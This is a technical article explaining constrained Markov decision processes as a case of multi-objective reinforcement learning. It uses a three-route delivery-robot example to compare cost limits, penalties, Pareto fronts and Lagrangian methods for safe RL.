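# Constrained Markov decision processes and safe reinforcement learning as a case of multi-objective reinforcement learning

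## How a constrained problem fits inside a multi-objective one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the agent must meet while earning it, such as a limit on collisions or on wear to a motor. The standard mathematical model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) is a book-length account of the theory. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent has several objectives, and the designer has not fixed how much each matters relative to the others and wants to see the possible trade-offs before choosing one. A constrained problem is a multi-objective problem in which the designer has already decided how to choose, by looking for the most reward the agent can earn while meeting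 the requirements.

### The models and a running example

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a distribution $\mu$ of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, that shrinks later rewards. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is deterministic if it never randomises. Its expected return is the average total of the rewards that it collects in a run:

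$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

In an ordinary MDP the task is to make this number as large as possible. A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds costs $c_1,\dots,c_m$. Each has an expected total $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ of the same form, and a limit $d_i$, the highest expected cost that the designer accepts:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

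A policy is feasible if it keeps every cost within its limit. Papers also call the limit a threshold, a budget or a constraint level. Some write each cost as a reward that must stay above a floor, which changes only the signs.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines a multi-objective MDP as an MDP whose reward is a vector with one entry per objective. Each policy then has a vector of expected returns, $\mathbf{J}(\pi) = (J_1(\pi),\dots,J_k(\pi))$. These vectors can only be partially ordered, because one policy may earn more than another on the first objective and less on the second. A policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal, and the return vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto front.

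The simplest way to choose a policy is the weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, which fixes a weight $w_i$ for each objective and maximises $\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)$. Because expectation is linear, this is an ordinary MDP with reward $\sum_i w_i r_i(s,a)$, and any standard algorithm applies. With one reward and one cost, the objective becomes $J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$, with $\lambda \ge 0$.

The running example is a delivery robot whose only decision on each run is which of three routes to take. Each route has a reward for the delivery and a cost for the risk to people along the way.

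| Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 4 | 0 |
| Corridor | 6 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 4 |

The designer sets a limit of 2 on expected cost. If the robot must always take the same route, Shortcut exceeds the limit and Corridor is the best remaining route, with reward 6. If the robot may randomise, it can take Long in half of the runs and Shortcut in the other half, which costs 2 and earns 7 on average. This mixture dominates Corridor, since it has the same cost and one more unit of reward. Corridor is therefore Pareto optimal among the three deterministic policies, none of which dominates another, but not when the designer also allows mixtures.

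### From limits to a rule of choice

Take any CMDP and collect its reward and costs in one vector, $(r, -c_1, \dots, -c_m)$, with minus signs because less cost is better. Leave the states, actions and transition probabilities alone. The result is a multi-objective MDP, and the only thing missing from it is the limits. They return as a rule for scoring policies:

$$f(\mathbf{J}(\pi)) = \begin{cases} J_r(\pi) & \text{if } J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i \text{ for every } i,\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

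If some policy is feasible, maximising $f$ over the policies of the multi-objective MDP is the same problem as solving the CMDP. A CMDP is therefore a multi-objective MDP plus this particular $f$. Roijers and colleagues similarly describe constrained problems as variants of the multi-objective MDP in which a policy that breaks any constraint ranks below every policy that meets them all, regardless of reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) includes a close relative, "ConSat", among its examples of multi-objective rules. ConSat still orders infeasible policies by how near they come to the limit, but it ranks feasible policies exactly as $f$ does.

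The ε-constraint method optimises one objective and turns the others into inequality constraints. Optimisation theorists used it long before reinforcement learning researchers did. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) credits it to Haimes and colleagues in 1971.

Papers differ on which class of problem contains the other. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* presents its constrained routing problem as "multiobjective" dynamic programming, whereas Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, call multi-objective problems a subclass of constrained ones. The conflict is only verbal. They use "multi-objective problem" to mean the search for a policy that meets a list of lower bounds, with nothing to maximise, which is a CMDP without its objective.

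If the CMDP has finitely many states and actions and at least one feasible policy, then at least one of the policies the rule picks is Pareto-optimal. Among the CMDP's optimal policies, let $\pi^*$ be one whose costs have the smallest sum. Such a policy exists because the achievable results form a closed and bounded set, as the next part explains. Suppose that some policy $\pi'$ dominates $\pi^*$. No cost of $\pi'$ is higher than the matching cost of $\pi^*$, so $\pi'$ is feasible. Its reward is at least as high as that of $\pi^*$, which already has the highest feasible reward, so the two rewards are equal. This means that $\pi'$ is also an optimal policy and that at least one of its costs is lower. But then its costs have a smaller sum, which contradicts the choice of $\pi^*$, so no policy dominates $\pi^*$.

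The words "at least one" matter when there are ties. If the robot's limit were raised to 5 and a fourth route, Alley, were added with reward 10 and cost 5, Shortcut and Alley would both be optimal for the CMDP. A solver could return either, though Shortcut earns the same reward at lower cost, because $f$ does not improve when the cost falls further below the limit. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove that every optimal policy is Pareto optimal when the scoring function improves strictly with each objective, and $f$ fails that condition. A weaker property holds in general. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls a policy weakly Pareto optimal if no other policy beats it on all objectives at once, and *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives the matching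 theorem that every solution of the ε-constraint method is weakly Pareto optimal. A designer who wants Pareto optimality can solve a second problem, minimising the sum of the costs among the policies that reach the best reward, which would rule out Alley in this example.

### Every Pareto-optimal policy solves some constrained problem

The converse has a shorter proof that does not require handling ties. Let $\pi^*$ be Pareto optimal, and set each limit to the cost that $\pi^*$ incurs, $d_i = J_{c_i}(\pi^*)$. Then $\pi^*$ is feasible. If another feasible policy earned more reward, it would dominate $\pi^*$, because none of its costs would be higher than those of $\pi^*$. This contradicts Pareto optimality, so $\pi^*$ solves this CMDP.

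In the route example, the best policy for a cost limit of 1 takes Shortcut in a quarter of the robot's runs and Long in the rest, earning 5.5 at a cost of 1. Raising the limit from 0 to 4 traces the whole front, from always taking Long to always taking Shortcut. Luo, Li and Pappas (2025) compare the constrained and Pareto formulations in *Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications* and point out that each limit gives one point. Covering the front by brute force would therefore require solving infinitely many constrained problems.

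*C-MORL* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) turns the converse into a learning method by solving constrained problems to fill in the Pareto front. It first trains a few policies, each on a different fixed weighted sum of the objectives. It then selects policies in sparsely covered parts of the front and extends each one by maximising each objective in turn, while keeping the expected return on every other objective to at least a fraction $\beta$ of its latest value. An ordinary ε-constraint search uses a grid of limits over all the objectives, and the size of the grid grows exponentially with their number. Because *C-MORL* starts from policies it has already trained, its number of training problems grows only linearly with the number of objectives.

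C-MORL reached the highest hypervolume on all ten benchmarks, which had two to nine objectives, with a lead of up to 35%. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of outcomes a set of policies dominates. The method follows its theory only loosely. Liu and colleagues prove a condition on the limits under which each new policy is Pareto optimal, but they use $\beta$ instead because the condition is too strict and takes too much computation to check. The value of $\beta$ seems to matter little. On a simulated four-legged robot, hypervolume was 3.05, 3.07 and 3.08 (in units of $10^5$) for $\beta$ of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each with a spread of about 0.25.

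### Why randomising makes the problem linear

Both proofs compare the results that policies can achieve, and the shape of that set explains most of what is special about CMDPs. The tool for describing it is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$\nu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

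Every expected total is a weighted sum of these frequencies, $(1-\gamma)J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\nu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, and the same holds for each cost. The frequencies themselves obey one linear equation per state, which balances the visits to the state against the ways of getting there. Any nonnegative $\nu$ that satisfies the equations belongs to an actual policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')$. Altman uses this correspondence to reduce the CMDP to a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and all the constraints are linear:

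$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\nu\ge 0}\;& \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\;& \sum_{a}\nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\nu(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s,\\ & \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,d_i\quad\text{for every } i.\end{aligned}$$

For the robot, the only unknowns are the probabilities of the three routes, and the program is to maximise $4p_L+6p_C+10p_S$ subject to $2p_C+4p_S\le 2$ and $p_L+p_C+p_S=1$. Compared with always taking Long, Corridor adds 1 unit of reward per unit of cost, and Shortcut adds 1.5. The best policy therefore uses the whole cost allowance on Shortcut, which gives $p_S = p_L = \tfrac12$.

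The set of achievable expected totals is therefore convex. Any average of two occupancy measures that satisfy the linear equations also satisfies them, and its expected totals lie on the straight line between the totals of the two. For costs averaged over time, Luo and Pappas show that the achievable results form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners come from deterministic policies. They also show that the Pareto front is a connected set of flat pieces on its surface. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) also places the front on the boundary of such a polytope, for discounted returns. The robot's polytope is a triangle with a corner for each route. Its front is the edge from Long to Shortcut, and Corridor is one unit of reward below the middle of that edge.

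An agent can get results halfway between those of two policies that differ in a single state by choosing between them at random each time it reaches that state. In problems with more than one state, the two choices should generally not be equally likely. By Luo and Pappas's formula, if the agent spends 40% of its time in that state under the first policy and 20% under the second, it should follow the first with probability 2/3.

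An optimal policy for a CMDP with $m$ limits needs to randomise in at most $m$ states. The linear program has one equation per state and one inequality per limit, and a corner solution has no more positive entries than the program has rows. Each state the agent visits needs at least one action, so at most $m$ actions are left over for randomising. The robot, which has one limit, mixes two routes in one place. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proved this bound in 1989 for long-run averages, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gave a discounted version in 1996 that also covers countably many states.

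A designer may still refuse to let the agent randomise at all. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, grants that a system that randomises is hard to explain and to hold to account. But ruling out randomisation can reduce the reward, and it makes the problem harder to compute, because deciding whether any deterministic policy is feasible is NP-hard (Feinberg, 2000). The proof encodes the Hamiltonian cycle problem as a CMDP. Each vertex of a directed graph becomes a state, each outgoing edge becomes an action, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves a chosen start vertex. With $N$ vertices, a deterministic policy has a discounted return of exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ only if it returns to the start every $N$ steps, which means that it visits every vertex once before returning. An upper and a lower limit on the return together require exactly that value,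 so any feasible deterministic policy traces a Hamiltonian cycle.

### One reward does not suffice

Although a CMDP is a multi-objective problem, weighting its objectives does not always turn it into an ordinary MDP with the same solution. In the route example, Corridor scores $6-2\lambda$ on $J_r - \lambda J_c$. This matches or beats Long's 4 only if $\lambda\le 1$ and Shortcut's $10-4\lambda$ only if $\lambda\ge 2$, so no weight makes Corridor optimal.

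| Policy | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=1.5$ | $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Corridor | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Half Long, half Shortcut | 5 | 4 | 3 |

If the robot must not randomise, then, no weighted sum will find the best feasible policy, Corridor. If it may randomise, missing Corridor does not matter, but the weight still cannot single out the policy the designer wants. When $\lambda$ is below 1.5, Shortcut alone is optimal and breaks the limit. When $\lambda$ is above 1.5, Long alone is optimal and leaves allowance unused. When $\lambda$ is exactly 1.5, which is the slope of the front, Long, Shortcut and all their mixtures tie at 4. These include the policy the designer wants, but also Shortcut in every run, which has twice the permitted cost. The right weight therefore narrows the search to an edge of the triangle but does not determine which policy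 on that edge to choose.

Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right weighted sum of objectives is enough to solve a CMDP. He cites Altman's book for the result that a CMDP can be rewritten as a linear program but not, in general, as an MDP with the same states and actions. This is because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. If only randomised policies solve the CMDP, any reward that makes one of them optimal, whether or not it is a weighted sum, also makes optimal some deterministic policy, which does not solve the CMDP.

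Szepesvári identifies the right policy among the tied winners by asking which one keeps its score when an opponent who wants a low score can change $\lambda$ afterwards. The score is $J_r-\lambda(J_c-2)$, which measures cost relative to the limit of 2. At $\lambda=1.5$, Long, Shortcut and the even mixture all score 7. The opponent can lower Long's score to 4 by setting $\lambda$ to 0, and can lower Shortcut's without limit by raising $\lambda$, but the even mixture scores 7 at every $\lambda$. Methods that learn the multiplier $\lambda$ therefore have to adjust it and the policy together.

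CMDPs also differ from MDPs in that they may have no policy that is best from every starting state, whereas an MDP has one. In Szepesvári's two-state example, the agent starts on the left with probability $\beta$ and on the right otherwise. Moving from left to right earns reward but uses up an allowance, which starting on the right replenishes. For $\beta$ above one half, the best policy stays on the left with probability $(2\beta-1)/\beta$, which is two thirds when $\beta$ is 0.75 and one when every run starts on the left. A policy that met its limit in training can therefore break it when reused with a different mix of starting states, even if nothing else changes.

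Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion by a stricter test. They require the single reward to order all policies the same way the multi-objective rule does, because training rarely finds the optimum and the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly. Only weighted sums pass this test. ConSat fails it unless every policy meets the limit, no policy exceeds it, or the two rewards already rank policies identically. If only the optimum matters and it is deterministic, a single reward does exist, such as one that gives the robot 1 for Corridor and 0 for anything else, but writing that reward requires already knowing the solution. Szepesvári draws a consequence for the reward hypothesis, the claim that one reward can express any goal. The dispute over that hypothesis bears on whether to state a safety requirement as a limit.

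### Requirements that are not limits on expected totals

The containment covers every requirement of the form $J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i$. Szepesvári notes that this form can express a ban on certain states. Each visit to a banned state incurs a cost of 1, and the limit is set to zero. Since costs are never negative, the average cost can be zero only if the policy has zero probability of visiting those states.

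Other requirements do not fit, because good moments can offset bad ones in an expected total. Gattami and colleagues mention communication networks in which the delay must stay acceptable at every time step, and a bound on the discounted sum of delays does not guarantee this. A limit on every single run is also stricter than a limit on the expected total. A policy that chooses Long for half of its runs and Shortcut for the other half would break a cap of 2 per run in half of its runs.

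For a related reason, the expected return $J_r$ cannot capture attitudes to risk. In Skalse and Abate's example, a designer prefers a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. This preference depends on how total reward varies across runs, and $J_r$ is only the mean.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies goals for the overall pattern of behaviour, expressed as convex functions of the occupancy measure. Examples are visiting all states as evenly as possible or staying close to an expert's visiting pattern. Expected totals are the linear case. CMDPs also belong to this family, which extends them in a different direction from multi-objective problems.

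Modal requirements, as Skalse and Abate call them, are the furthest from a limit on totals. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". Whether a robot complies depends on the moves available to it along the way, including those it never made, so a sum over the states it visited and the actions it took generally cannot determine whether it complied.

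## Choosing between a limit and an objective for safety

A designer with a safety requirement has to decide how to state it before choosing an algorithm. The designer can set a limit on expected cost or treat the cost as an objective. Treating it as an objective means either penalizing the cost with a weight fixed before training, or computing the Pareto front and then picking a policy from it. These approaches use the same states, actions and cost function, but they differ in when the designer settles the trade-off between safety and reward, and in what the designer has to know at that point.

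### Arguments for a limit

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposes constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, the problem of keeping an agent from doing harm while it learns by trial and error. The paper starts from safety engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. A limit expresses this directly, whereas a single reward has to express it through a penalty.

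Ray and colleagues object to penalties mainly because nobody can check, before training, which penalty corresponds to a given safety specification. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. For the delivery robot, the cost drops abruptly from 4 to 0 as the weight passes 1.5. They also object that a fixed penalty does not keep the agent safe during training, even if the final policy is safe. This is a weaker argument for limits, because stating a limit does not keep the agent safe during training either. They acknowledge that a CMDP defines the acceptable policies without describing how to stay among them while learning.

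OpenAI's announcement of its *Safety Gym* software (2019) describes setting a limit as a way to "pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". Its example is a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be profitable. With a limit, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

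Critics reply that specifying safe behavior is still difficult, because somebody has to write the cost function, and an agent can stay within its limit while doing harm that the function omits. Ray and colleagues answer that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. A reward learned for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. This conjecture is plausible, but they do not test it. Ray and colleagues accept that their argument for separation also supports multi-objective methods, which can have a separate cost function too.

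Ray and colleagues prefer limits for a different reason. They argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The limit marks that point, and multi-objective reinforcement learning has no standard equivalent. This argument suits some costs, such as the temperature of a motor that is already running well below its rating. It suits the robot's cost less well, because that cost measures risk to people, and a cost of 1 is still better for them than a cost of 2. Even the benchmark rules that Ray and colleagues propose give credit for cost saved below the limit. If two agents meet the limit and earn the same reward, the one with the lower average cost over training is considered better.

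Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more broadly against fixed penalties in deep learning. One of their examples is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x \le \epsilon$. Cosine falls as sine rises, so the best feasible point is where $\sin x=\epsilon$. A fixed penalty replaces the limit with the single score $\cos x + c\sin x$. The graph of this score is an arch, so its minimum is always at one end of the interval. For $c<1$ the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and for $c>1$ it is at 0, which meets the limit but gives the worst possible value of the cosine. Setting $c$ to the correct Lagrange multiplier does not help. If $\epsilon=0.6$, the multiplier is 0.75, and the right answer scores $0.8+0.75\times0.6=1.25$, which is the highest score on the interval, so minimising the score cannot find it.

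A CMDP can have this problem if the designer forbids randomising, or if the agent's neural network can represent only some of the possible policies. Otherwise, at the right weight, the best policy that meets the limit also has the highest weighted score, though policies that break the limit may tie with it.

Fixed penalties are also hard to tune. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. The 14 smallest left the average at about 50% to 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes, which set how fast a Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the constraint) changes in response to a violation. Fifteen of them reached the target, and the other five were too small for the multiplier to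 grow in time. Accuracy was 84% at the target, compared with 74% for the nearest penalty. Ramirez and colleagues grant that a finer search might well find a penalty that works, somewhere between 1 and 2.15, so the test shows only that a step size is easier to choose than a penalty.

The remaining argument for limits does not depend on penalties being hard to tune. A stated limit is a claim about the system that other people can check and dispute, and anyone who relaxes it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. Much of this benefit comes from writing the limit down, which a team using a penalty can also do. It could publish a limit of 2, search for a penalty that meets it, and submit the result to the same check. With a constrained method, though, training uses the published limit directly, so the two cannot diverge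 unnoticed.

Ramirez and colleagues apply their claim only to non-negotiable requirements. They think penalties or multi-objective methods may be more appropriate for soft preferences, for one objective among several, and for proxy measures with no clear threshold. A hard limit on such a quantity would separate acceptable from unacceptable values more sharply than the problem itself does.

### Arguments for an objective

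The case for a multi-objective approach to AI safety begins with the fact that people want a system to do its task, avoid harm, obey the law and respect social norms all at once. An agent that maximises one simple quantity will sacrifice anything else whenever doing so increases that quantity. Adding the missing concerns as further objectives reduces this danger, but the concerns can conflict, so someone has to trade them off. Separate objectives let people see how a policy does on each one and change the balance when their priorities change. An agent trained on a single combined reward has to learn a new policy whenever the combination changes. Skalse and Abate cite Vamplew and colleagues (2022) for the wider claim that multi-objective learning captures aspects of intelligence that a single reward cannot.

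Most of this criticism applies to a single reward and not to limits, since a CMDP also keeps its costs separate. Two complaints are specific to limits. One is that a limit gives no credit for reducing cost further once it is met, so the designer cannot ask for less cost at a small loss of reward. A possible remedy is to keep the limit and add a mild penalty on cost below it. In the route example, this gives only coarse control because the front is a straight line. A penalty weight below 1.5 changes nothing, and one above 1.5 makes the robot take Long every time. On a front with more corners, the policy could settle at a corner in between.

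The other complaint is that a designer may set a limit without knowing its price. Raising the robot's limit from 2 to 3 lets it take Shortcut in three quarters of its runs instead of half, which lifts the reward from 7 to 8.5. The extra unit of cost buys 1.5 units of reward, and 1.5 is the Lagrange multiplier. In general, if $J_r^*(d)$ is the best reward available under the limit $d$, then wherever this function has a slope,

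$$\lambda^*(d)=\frac{\mathrm{d}J_r^*(d)}{\mathrm{d}d}.$$

The cosine example follows the same rule. The best feasible cosine is $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$. As the limit $\epsilon$ rises, this cosine falls at the rate $\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$, which equals the multiplier that Ramirez and colleagues derive.

A limit therefore implies an exchange rate between reward and cost, even if the designer has not considered one. By keeping the limit at 2, the designer gives up the 1.5 units of reward that one more unit of cost would bring. Suppose a second robot, whose cost measures the same risk, has a limit with a rate of only 0.5. Moving one unit of allowance from the second robot to the first would raise total reward by one unit and leave total risk unchanged. Constrained methods that learn a multiplier also produce this rate, so the designer can inspect it and revise the limit. The rate is less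 informative when the robot is not allowed to randomise. Raising the limit from 2 to 3 then adds no reward, because Corridor is still the best route, while raising it to 4 lifts the reward from 6 to 10.

### Choosing after seeing the whole front

Critics of fixed penalties object mainly to having to guess the weight. Computing the whole Pareto front before anyone chooses a policy avoids that problem. The designer sees the reward and cost of each policy and picks an outcome, as OpenAI recommends. The slope of the front shows how much reward is lost by tightening the limit slightly.

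Some of the criticism still applies. A method that builds the front from weighted sums still misses Corridor, and it may return only Long and Shortcut, which the designer must then know to mix. Learning the front also means training policies that nobody intends to use. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but a robot that learns in the street would have to run Shortcut, at twice the permitted cost, to measure its reward. Accountability also suffers if the designer decides how much risk is acceptable after seeing the rewards. Writing the limit down beforehand and applying it to the finished front avoids this problem.

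### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that a single reward can express any goal. If so, limits and separate objectives are at most conveniences. Ray and colleagues cite the hypothesis to support their view that cost functions can express a vast range of constraints. It is awkward support, because later work found that the hypothesis does not cover some goals, including limits.

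Skalse and Abate's result about weighted sums means that, except in degenerate cases, a single reward cannot express a limit, a strict priority order or the rule of maximising the worst-performing objective. This counts against relying on a single reward, but it does not favour limits over other nonlinear rules.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly which preferences a single reward can express. They prove that a suitable reward and discount exist if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

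- Completeness: the preferences compare any two options, if only to call them equal.
- Transitivity: they never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
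- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories scales the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

Bowling and colleagues show with a small example that a limit can violate independence, and the delivery robot provides another. With a limit of 2, Corridor is preferred to Shortcut because Shortcut is infeasible. Now suppose the robot takes Long in half of its runs in both cases. Corridor mixed with Long earns 5 at a cost of 1, and Shortcut mixed with Long earns 7 at a cost of 2. Both mixtures are feasible, so the preference reverses and the mixture with Shortcut is preferred.

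Whether this is a fault depends on what the cost measures. If it measures wear on a motor, the reversal makes sense, because less wear on Long leaves room for more on Shortcut. If it measures danger to people, the reversal is harder to defend, because runs on Long don't make the people along Shortcut any safer. A designer who rejects the reversal may want a limit on every run.

### Between a limit and an objective

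A lexicographic ordering ranks objectives by priority and uses a lower one only to break ties. With cost ranked first, the robot always takes Long, because no reward can make up for any cost. Thresholded lexicographic ordering is less strict. It treats all costs at or below a threshold as equally good and then compares rewards. Skalse and Abate's ConSat rule is close to this. Thresholded ordering differs from a CMDP when no policy is feasible. If roadworks closed Long and the limit were 1, the CMDP would have no solution, whereas the thresholded ordering would choose Corridor, the remaining route with the lowest cost.

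A constrained multi-objective MDP has several objectives to trade off and limits that every policy must meet. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define its solution as the set of feasible policies that no other feasible policy dominates. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Balanced*, call essentially the same set the safe Pareto frontier. Kim and colleagues' method lets users choose among these policies by specifying how much each objective matters, without retraining the agent. This would suit a robot whose owner may trade speed against battery life but may not trade away safety. Kim and colleagues point out that treating each limit as an extra objective, and adjusting its weight until the policy meets the limit, is the Lagrangian method.

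*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a policy can be Pareto optimal among the safe policies even though an unsafe one dominates it. Computing the ordinary Pareto front of the rewards and then deleting the policies that break a limit can therefore miss some of the Pareto-optimal safe policies.

| Policy | Delivery reward | Battery reward | Cost |
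|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Corridor | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Half Long, half Shortcut | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Shortcut is best on both rewards, so it is the only policy on the ordinary front, and deleting it as infeasible leaves nothing. Yet Corridor and the even mixture are both feasible, and no feasible policy dominates either of them. Filtering the front this way fails because the front ignores cost. If cost were a third objective, both policies would be on the front and would survive the deletion. Long would survive too, but a second comparison on the two rewards would then remove it. This larger front takes more work to compute, and it still includes unsafe policies before the deletion.

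Li and colleagues learn the safe front directly. To pick a policy for a given set of preference weights $w_i$, they minimise

$$\mu\log\sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(V_i^*+\iota-J_i(\pi))}{\mu}\right)$$

over the safe policies. Here $V_i^*$ is the best value of objective $i$ that any safe policy achieves, $\iota$ is a small positive constant, and $\mu$ controls the smoothing. When $\mu$ is small, the score is close to the largest weighted shortfall from these best values. With positive weights, each choice of weights leads to a single combination of returns, and varying the weights reaches every point of the safe front. This avoids the ties that a weighted sum leaves along a straight edge, although the proof relies on randomised policies.

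They also prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs while learning meets the limits. Their algorithm estimates rewards optimistically, to encourage exploration, and costs pessimistically. If the pessimistic estimate for a new policy exceeds the limit, the agent chooses at random before each run between that policy and one known to be safe. Suppose the safe policy is Long and an untried route might cost as much as 4. Under a limit of 2, the agent has to choose Long with probability $(4-2)/(4-0)=1/2$. Once experience lowers the upper estimate to 3, a probability of 1/3 is enough. The guarantee covers the expected cost of this random choice, so a single run on the new route can still cost 4.

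In its basic form, the algorithm needs to know a policy that stays strictly below every limit, along with that policy's cost. Li and colleagues suggest that a cautious, rule-based controller could serve as this policy in a self-driving car. The learned policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, but halving the margin between the safe policy's cost and the limit quadruples the main safety-related term in the bound. If the designer knows a safe policy but not its cost, the agent can first run that policy to estimate the cost, still without violations. If the designer knows no safe policy, the agent has to find one and may break limits during the search, though the total violation stays within a bound that does not grow with the number of episodes. These theorems hold for finite sets of states and actions and do not cover the neural-network policies that most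 robots would need.

### A decision procedure

1. Ask whether anyone can defend a particular level of cost without mentioning reward, such as a legal maximum or a rated temperature. If not, treat the cost as an objective and compute the front.
2. If such a level exists, write it down as a limit before training. Then ask whether a cheap run may make up for an expensive one. If it may not, limit the cost of each run instead of the average.
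3. Solve the problem and look at the multiplier. If the price seems wrong, change the limit openly and record the reason.
4. If several task objectives are still undecided, or cost below the limit still matters, use a constrained multi-objective MDP with those quantities as objectives. If the limit may prove impossible to meet, use a thresholded ordering so that the agent has a fallback.
5. If the agent will learn outside a simulator, find a policy that is known to be safe before training begins.

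## Finding a policy: Lagrangian methods, Constrained Policy Optimization and Pareto-front methods

Once the designer sets a limit, an algorithm has to find a policy that meets it. The linear program works when the problem is small and the designer knows the transition probabilities. For a walking robot with a dozen joints, the designer has neither a list of states nor the probabilities, so they usually train a neural network in many small steps. The main methods all weigh reward against cost at each step, but differ in how they set the weight and how often they change it.

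### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method keeps the weighted sum but treats the weight as a second unknown. With one cost, it looks for a solution to

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

It alternates between two updates. With $\lambda$ held fixed, it improves the policy on the ordinary reward $r-\lambda c$, using any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It then measures the cost of the new policy and changes the weight, with a step size $\eta$:

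$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big).$$

The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it has allowance to spare.

For any $\lambda$, the inner maximum is at least as high as the best feasible reward, because the penalty term never lowers a feasible policy's score. The lowest of these maxima is called the dual value, and the duality gap is the difference between it and the best feasible reward. For the delivery robot with a limit of 2, Long scores $4+2\lambda$, Corridor 6 and Shortcut $10-2\lambda$. The highest of these scores is smallest at $\lambda=1.5$, where it equals 7. This is the dual value whether or not the robot may randomise, because a mixture of routes never scores more than the best route in it. If the robot may randomise, its best feasible reward is also 7 and the gap is zero; otherwise, its best feasible reward is Corridor's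 6 and the gap is 1.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero for randomised policies in general, assuming that rewards are bounded and that some policy stays strictly within every limit. Because the achievable expected totals form a convex set, the best reward is a concave function of the limits, and the zero gap follows by a standard theorem. If the robot may not randomise, the function is a staircase, which is not concave.

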